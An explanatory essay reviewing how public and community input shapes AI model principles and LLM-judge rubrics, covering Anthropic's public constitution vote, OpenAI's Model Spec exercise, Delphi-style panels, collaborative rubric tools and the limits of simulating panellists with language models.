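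The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing principles. In pilots without such examples, people had often been confused and made proposals that were off the subject. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement.)

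Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Each person had cast 38 votes, so they had voted on at most about one in seven of the 275 remaining statements, whereas members of a Delphi panel normally rate every item.

To turn the statements into principles, the researchers took those with the highest scores for agreement across groups until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's own list, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. The lowest score that made the list was 0.723. The software had found two groups, so a statement needed support from about 85% of both, which is stricter than most Delphi thresholds. But the cut-off resulted from the length of Anthropic's list, not from a view about how much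 agreement is enough.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, much as an LLM judge applies a rubric. Developers then train the chatbot to prefer answers like the ones picked. Participants had no further round in which to check the merged list.

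Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on language and maths, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

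The models also differed in which questions they would answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists know it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, and its answers matched those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. This makes sense if people want a chatbot to be impartial rather than share their opinions, but it means a developer can't check whether a model follows the public's wishes by comparing its opinions with the public's.

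Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated this for specific principles. Since only the principles differed, the public's list probably did change the model, but this does not show that the model does what people asked for.

It's also unclear how well such a vote protects minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic and participatory but also a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose the score to guard against majority rule, but it only protects groups that the software finds. Suppose 20 of the 1,002 participants used canes and were spread evenly across the two groups. If all 20 rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score about 0.96, equal to the highest score in the actual vote.

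Participants mostly agreed with each other. On a polarisation index from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, the score a statement gets when 87.5% accept it and the rest reject it. But it is easy to agree that AI should be respectful. People are more likely to disagree about what it should do when respect conflicts with truthfulness, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

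### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked people to judge answers instead of principles. Its Model Spec, a public document, describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later, larger exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in the later exercise, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

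Participants saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, each with four answers written by AI. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, rated prepared criteria and could add their own. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec.

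The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers at OpenAI decided which to accept. The company reports that it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise by the consultancy OwnYourAI, one change clarified that the models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, regardless of politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI feared large-scale targeting of individuals. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed to do more work on safeguards.

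In the version of the Spec published that October, OpenAI (2025) still barred erotica in most contexts. It told models to respond to indirect hints at suicide as they would to direct ones, and included an example in which a chatbot criticises conversion therapy as unscientific. The passages on suicide and conversion therapy cover topics from the exercise, but OpenAI doesn't mention the participants beside either, so outsiders can't tell whether these changes came from the public.

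The exercise's legitimacy is fairly strong in terms of effect, because the Spec applies to products that hundreds of millions of people use, but weaker in terms of who decides. OpenAI warned that public input was less likely to change its more basic rules. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, as a second Delphi round would have done, so nobody checked whether the researchers had understood participants' views correctly.

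Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, later released the criteria from this exercise, about 15,000 of them for 986 requests. Participants had rated six prepared criteria per request from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Nobody else saw the criteria that people added themselves, so each of those has only its author's rating. To allow for this, the researchers weight each criterion by

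mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A criterion that one person rates 8 has a weight of 8, while one that 16 people rate 8 on average has only twice that weight. This gives unusual ideas a chance, but it is a guess about how much support they would have had if more people had rated them. Organisers of a Delphi panel would measure that support by sending the new criteria to everyone.

The researchers also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion that the chatbot should leave out moral and religious commentary and another that it should explain the Islamic context. The short version leaves out both and keeps a neutral tone, sources, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. The Islamic context may well have mattered most to someone who knew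 the region. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They also tested the criteria on new answers and new people, which the workshop and Delphi studies on AI mostly did not do. In a follow-up study, 982 people, of whom 297 had not taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, putting about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. A rubric can therefore predict what a crowd prefers on average and still often be wrong about an individual. A small group's views are also hardest to see in the average preference. The short version of the rubric did as well as the full one and would be more manageable for developers.

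OpenAI still describes collective alignment as something it is investing in, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026.

### Whether participation has to be large and end in agreement

These exercises grew out of Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. According to OODA Loop, the company's Collective Alignment team also grew out of the programme. In its call for proposals, OpenAI asked for processes that could scale to any size, required at least 500 participants, and acknowledged that some benefits of meeting in person might be lost.

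In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly analysed the teams' reports, interviewed some team members, and found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis. They question several of the programme's assumptions, including that participation must work at a large scale and should end in consensus.

Moats and Ganguly object to scale because a procedure for everyone has to be generic, and small groups can easily be outvoted or asked about the wrong problems. They nearly focused on the wrong problem themselves in a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They had the teachers use ChatGPT to write quiz questions and expected them to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a fox. The teachers didn't mind the fox, but one worried that if ChatGPT wrote similar questions for schools across the country, students could predict what would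 be in the quiz. The researchers had not thought of this problem, and it came up only after the teachers had tried the tool and talked about it.

Moats and Ganguly argue that values can become less useful as more people share them. American Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but that gives little guidance on how a chatbot should answer an everyday question. One of the ten teams, Recursive Public, thought that too much emphasis on consensus could hide the range of opinions. It grouped statements by theme and used them to start in-person discussions.

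They also object that OpenAI had not committed to using the results. They cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who said that such exercises are merely "market research" if nothing is at stake. The 2025 exercise partly addresses this objection, since it led to changes in the Spec, but OpenAI was still free to ignore the participants.

A defender of large votes can reply that a company with one chatbot for hundreds of millions of people has to give it some default behaviour. If the company consults only small communities, its employees will choose the defaults for everyone else. Large votes can also satisfy participants who lose. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to divisive questions. Eighty-nine per cent thought the result was fair, even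 if their own value had not come out on top, which is evidence that participants accepted the result but not that it was legitimate.

The defender can add that a large process can let people deliberate together instead of voting privately. Another of OpenAI's teams, Common Ground, divided a representative sample into video calls of three or four people, who decided on principles together. A large process can also preserve disagreement, as the full list of criteria from *CoVal* does by keeping the contradictions. Moats and Ganguly accept much of this. They reject the idea that organisers must choose between scale and care for particular people, and mention the projects by Common Ground and Recursive Public as ways to combine them.

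The reply works well for general questions, such as whether a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, but badly for guide canes. Most voters don't know what a guide cane looks like and have little at stake, so the voters need to be cane users. Moats and Ganguly suggest holding Polis-style votes within particular communities, on problems and experiences instead of principles. A charity could do this with several hundred cane users and then take the statements that divided them to a Delphi panel or a workshop, where people could explain their views.

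Only one of the ten teams, Inclusive AI, specifically recruited groups that such votes tend to overlook, namely people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South. It found that satisfaction with different voting methods did not differ significantly between the two groups, but did differ between people who already trusted AI and people who didn't. A chatbot moderated the discussions, and Moats and Ganguly suggest that people who distrust AI may need a human moderator.

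### Reports from everyday use

People can also judge AI outputs one at a time, as they come across them in their own work. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets them do this and tested it with 26 college students for two weeks. After a conversation with ChatGPT, a student could fill in a short form describing what happened, what the purpose was and how it went, add a link to the conversation, and rate it from 1 to 5. The researchers received 206 reports and could analyse 194.

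The average rating was a high 4.19, but in 23% of the conversations the students' notes or ratings indicated that they did not get what they wanted. One student rated a long conversation 4 and called the answers helpful, but added that they were inaccurate about 10% of the time. The rating alone would have made this conversation look like a success. Students reported failure in 30% of the conversations where they asked follow-up questions and in 12% of the others. These figures cover only conversations that students thought worth reporting, so they are not estimates of how often ChatGPT fails.

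Unlike voters on Polis, the students were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to imagine what they would want. But they worked separately and never saw each other's reports, so two students who disagreed about what makes an explanation good wouldn't find out. Reports like these could supply the items for the first round of a Delphi panel. For example, cane users could send in pictures that annoyed them and explain why.

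Ojewale and colleagues call their approach community-centred, and the students did decide whether a conversation had failed. But the researchers acknowledge that they designed the form and the categories of failure without the students. They suggest that future projects hold focus groups or design sessions before collecting reports, so that the community can decide what to measure.

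## Language models as drafters, moderators and stand-in panellists

Questionnaires, votes and reports from everyday use leave organisers with a lot of text to read. Health CARE-AI, for example, never formally analysed its 1,887 comments. A language model can read that many comments in minutes and draft new wording from them. It can also help a group work out the criteria for an LLM judge, or answer the questionnaire in place of panellists. Organisers need much stronger evidence before they use a model to replace panellists than to draft or moderate, because drafting and moderating still leave people to say what they want.

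### Rewriting statements between rounds

In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello (2026) randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, which passed if at least 75% agreed. For one panel, people rewrote the failed statements. For the other, a chain of language-model programs searched the comments for suggested references, summarised the supporting documents, and drafted a new version with a log linking each change to a comment or source. Two researchers checked every AI draft before the panel saw it.

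| Who revised | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Net gain among failed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| AI, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 (73%) |

Nello concludes that the AI rescued a greater proportion of the failed statements, but the proportions are nearly identical. The AI rescued more statements because more had failed on its panel. That first-round gap is striking, since both panels rated the same wording and their members were assigned at random. Some of the AI panel's gain may be a return to normal after unusually harsh first-round ratings. Neither panel rated the failed statements again unchanged, so the study can't show how many would have passed anyway.

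It also can't show what the human checks contributed, because no panel received unchecked drafts. The drafts needed only four small edits, three of which deleted a sentence beginning with "However". For Nello, the small number of edits is a sign of good drafting. In a rubric, though, a sentence beginning with "However" may well state when a criterion doesn't apply. No measurements support the paper's conclusion that AI speeds up revision, since nobody recorded the reviewers' time or the cost.

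For a community panel, the log may be more useful than the drafting. If an organiser had merged "Why do they always make us old?" into an item about walking sticks, the person who wrote the comment could see that in the log and object.

### Sorting agreement by the reasons behind it

A percentage doesn't show why panellists gave their ratings. To keep those reasons, Speed and Metwally (2025) asked panellists to justify every rating, then classified each item by both its ratings and the reasons for them. Their study, *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, was funded by Google. The table adds invented examples from a cane panel.

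| Class | Definition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agree (or disagree), for shared reasons that apply generally | The cane has white sections |
| Conditional | Ratings vary, but the reasons point to the same condition | Red bands are right if the user is deafblind, and wrong otherwise |
| Operational | 67–74% lean the same way, and the rest have minor reservations | The tip touches the ground |
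| Divergent | Neither the ratings nor the reasons fit together | A wooden stick in a picture set in 1900 |

The conditional class could be very useful for rubrics. If half of a panel rates red bands 9 and the other half rates them 2, an ordinary consensus rule discards the item, even if all the panellists would agree on when the bands belong in a picture. On a panel of six experts in strength training, 94 of 159 items were conditional and 60 were strong.

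However, the AI had little to do with this result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped prepare the questionnaires and answered the questions as an extra respondent, but a human facilitator read and coded all the reasons. The facilitator could also move an item from divergent to conditional after asking for clarification, and no second person checked these decisions. A facilitator who wants agreement could find a shared condition where there isn't one. Organisers could guard against this by sending the conditional wording back to the panel for a vote. Speed and Metwally did not do this because they held only one round.

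In a separate comparison on insomnia, Gemini's ratings matched the majority of six sleep specialists on 19 of 20 items. The specialists gave reasons based on experience and on what is practical, but Gemini gave neither. A newer model could easily write "in my experience" about using a cane, but it would have no such experience.

Speed and Metwally also compared the senior experts with less experienced practitioners, who often gave answers like "depends on the person". They conclude that such answers would have diluted the result. On a community panel, a vague answer like this may be the start of a condition that the person hasn't yet put into words. An organiser, or a model instructed to follow up, could ask "Which person?" before anyone dismisses the answer.

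### Working out the criteria for an LLM judge together

In most tools for building an LLM judge, one person writes the criteria. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. One recalled that others had kept only the requirements they thought the model could handle. Some subject experts wanted to discuss criteria with colleagues, but only after thinking alone.

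The researchers then built a website, MultEval, where a team sees its shared criteria beside a set of outputs and the judge's verdicts on them. A member can reword a criterion in a private workspace, run the judge again and see which verdicts change. The member then submits the new wording as a proposal, with an example attached, and others comment on it or like or dislike it. An administrator accepts or rejects the proposal.

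Having cane users test the guide cane rubric on pictures could have caught the confusion over how many white sections it required. If the judge had wrongly required two, the users would have seen good canes fail and could have corrected the wording at once. Blind users would need descriptions of the pictures.

MultEval also labels each disagreement as being about meaning, expectations of how a criterion will work, information, goals or taste. Better information can settle some disputes but not a conflict of goals, so a reliable label would help a group decide what to do next. Chiang and colleagues tested the labels on 40 proposals that GPT-5 had written. The model's agreement with the researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 for information but only 0.26 for goals and 0.28 for taste. On three of the five labels, the researchers' own first attempts agreed with each other only about as often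 as chance would predict.

In the user study, four education specialists from one American university spent half an hour on a video call writing criteria for a chatbot that advises teachers. They chose to talk for ten minutes before using the tool, to merge their lists and agree on vocabulary. They then struggled to decide how specific the criteria should be. Some doubted that changing a word would affect the judge, but they didn't have time to test this.

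They also resisted choosing an administrator at first, because "we're all equal", but later changed their minds. The person they chose saw the job as logistics and accepted the proposals without review, even though the software gave that person the final word. If a developer held this role on a project with cane users, the cane users would only be consulted, however many proposals they wrote.

Chiang and colleagues designed MultEval for people who work at different times, but the four-person team in their study could talk throughout and hardly needed the tool's comments and history. The study therefore doesn't show whether people can negotiate criteria asynchronously. The team members also shared a profession and many of its values, which makes agreement easier than it would be in most communities.

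### Panels made up of models

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, gave language models 180 questions from an earlier Delphi study about the role of AI in pathology by 2030. The original 24 experts had reached consensus on 141 of the questions, or 78%. The models reached it on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary when a question is repeated.

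"Consensus" here meant that one model gave similar ratings when the researchers asked it the same question five times, with no feedback and no second round. At a temperature of 0, where answers hardly vary, Meta's Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, including the 39 that had divided the experts. Its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of the 180 questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that such agreement reflects internal consistency and is not evidence that the model is right.

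The answers date from mid-2024 and came from Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models might come closer to the experts' ratings, but a newer model's agreement with itself would be no more informative.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is a more serious attempt. It gave five simulated experts different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each made an estimate and explained it, another model summarised the answers anonymously, and the simulated experts revised their estimates. The main models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025.

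To check accuracy, the researchers hid the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked both models to estimate them in a single round. Each model's estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or higher. The researchers also repeated an earlier study in which two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI's help. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human panels by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by almost 17.

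This is good evidence that models can help with estimates. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also reports that small groups of models were more accurate after discussion than a larger pool of separate answers. But these tests check estimates against facts, and preferences can't be checked that way.

### Why models agree so easily

The five simulated experts in the study by Lorenz and Fritz did not provide five independent opinions. In a repeat of another cybersecurity study, different personas running on the same model gave first estimates only 2.4 percentage points apart, and the gap fell to 0.5 points after feedback. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the invented backgrounds.

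Adding more personas can't fix this. Suppose each simulated panellist's rating misses the community's average by an error, that these errors are equally large on average, and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The mean of n ratings is then only as precise as the mean of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ratings. If ρ is 0.5, five simulated panellists are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. Human panellists also share errors, especially if they all come from one charity, but organisers can recruit elsewhere. Extra personas on one model all draw on the same training.

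Models in conversation can also agree more than people would. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with a model given that person's initial answer, then let the models discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words, 99% of the reasoning groups agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

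An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error sometimes runs the other way. In a small test with 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, Shao found that the simulated groups converged less than the real ones. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated users with 2,073 real people choosing between visual designs, and also found the simulated users too evenly divided. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as the real users in 53% of 78 tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. Where a task had only two designs, guessing would have been right half the time. The models' explanations were wordy and full of praise, but generic. All three researchers work for a company that sells studies with real users, so they have an interest in this result. Still, their study is the closest test here to judging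 AI pictures, and the models did far worse in it than on the cybersecurity estimates.

A simulated panel of blind people might also complain too little. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared real social media posts with posts that three models wrote as people with various disabilities, including blindness. The models' posts often idealised these lives and left out the difficulties. The models were small or old, and a better one might write more convincing complaints. But the cane rubric consists largely of things that annoyed people, so a panel with a cheerful bias would be particularly bad at writing it.

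### What an accurate simulation would still lack

If a future model could predict cane users' verdicts on new pictures almost perfectly, a developer could use its predictions to build a very good rubric. Someone would still have to ask cane users for their verdicts to check the predictions. Knowing what the community prefers is also not the same as having its consent, just as an accurate poll does not replace an election.

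*Justice After Identity (2026)* argues that governments can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a model what it would say. Those affected must be able to correct how a model represents them and to challenge how much weight their views receive. A simulated panellist can't refuse to take part or tell a newspaper that the rubric is wrong. *Cognitive Digital Twins (2026)* adds that institutions may be most tempted to simulate people when the real ones would be slow, expensive or resistant. The developer may need to hear why they resist.

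A workshop with ten cane users doesn't have the consent of all the others either, as a defender might point out, and this limits what any small panel can claim. But those ten had the chance to object, and others can ask them what happened. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method (2025)* argues that critics who stress the value of participation are mostly attacking a complete replacement of people, which its authors had not seen anyone propose. Pantanowitz and colleagues have since suggested that AI might one day stand in for expert panels in new Delphi studies, although they don't advocate replacing human experts altogether.

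A community could still consent to some uses of a model. A charity's members, for example, might write a rubric, let an LLM judge apply it to thousands of pictures, and keep the right to overrule it. The judge would then have authority because the members chose to use it, not because it was accurate.

For many small communities, the realistic alternative to a simulated panel may be an engineer's guess at what they want. A simulated panel could improve on that guess, provided the developer presents the result as its own draft and not as the community's view. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents (2026)* warns that simulated research can otherwise create an illusion of involvement while silencing the people concerned.

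### Finding bad questions before people see them

The best case for simulated panellists is in testing draft questionnaires, because their answers don't have to be right. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates 50 varied personas, has a model answer each question as each persona, and records the reasoning before the answer. It then looks for questions that the personas interpreted differently, and the researcher decides what to change.

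One draft survey asked people how often they had come across content that AI had created or substantially changed. A persona who knew little about AI expected to be bad at spotting such content and answered "rarely". One who knew a lot expected to be good at it and answered "often". The question mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they recognise, so the suggested rewording asks about content they *believed* came from AI. A question with two plausible readings needs rewriting whether or not real people would have given those answers.

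Hazra and colleagues report that the simulations produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than human pilot studies did, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve researchers who tried the system on their own studies found it useful. Lorenz and Fritz also discovered an ambiguous question through simulation, though by accident. Most of their simulated experts gave oddly low estimates of ransom payments, and the written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, the estimates moved much closer to those of the human experts.

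On a cane panel, such a test might reveal the different readings of "The cane user should look independent", and the organisers could split the item before anyone rated it. They would still need a pilot with a few cane users, because a model might miss a reading that only blind people would think of, much as GPT-4o's rubric required a screen on a device for blind readers. The test also wouldn't detect a rating scale that a screen reader can't read aloud.
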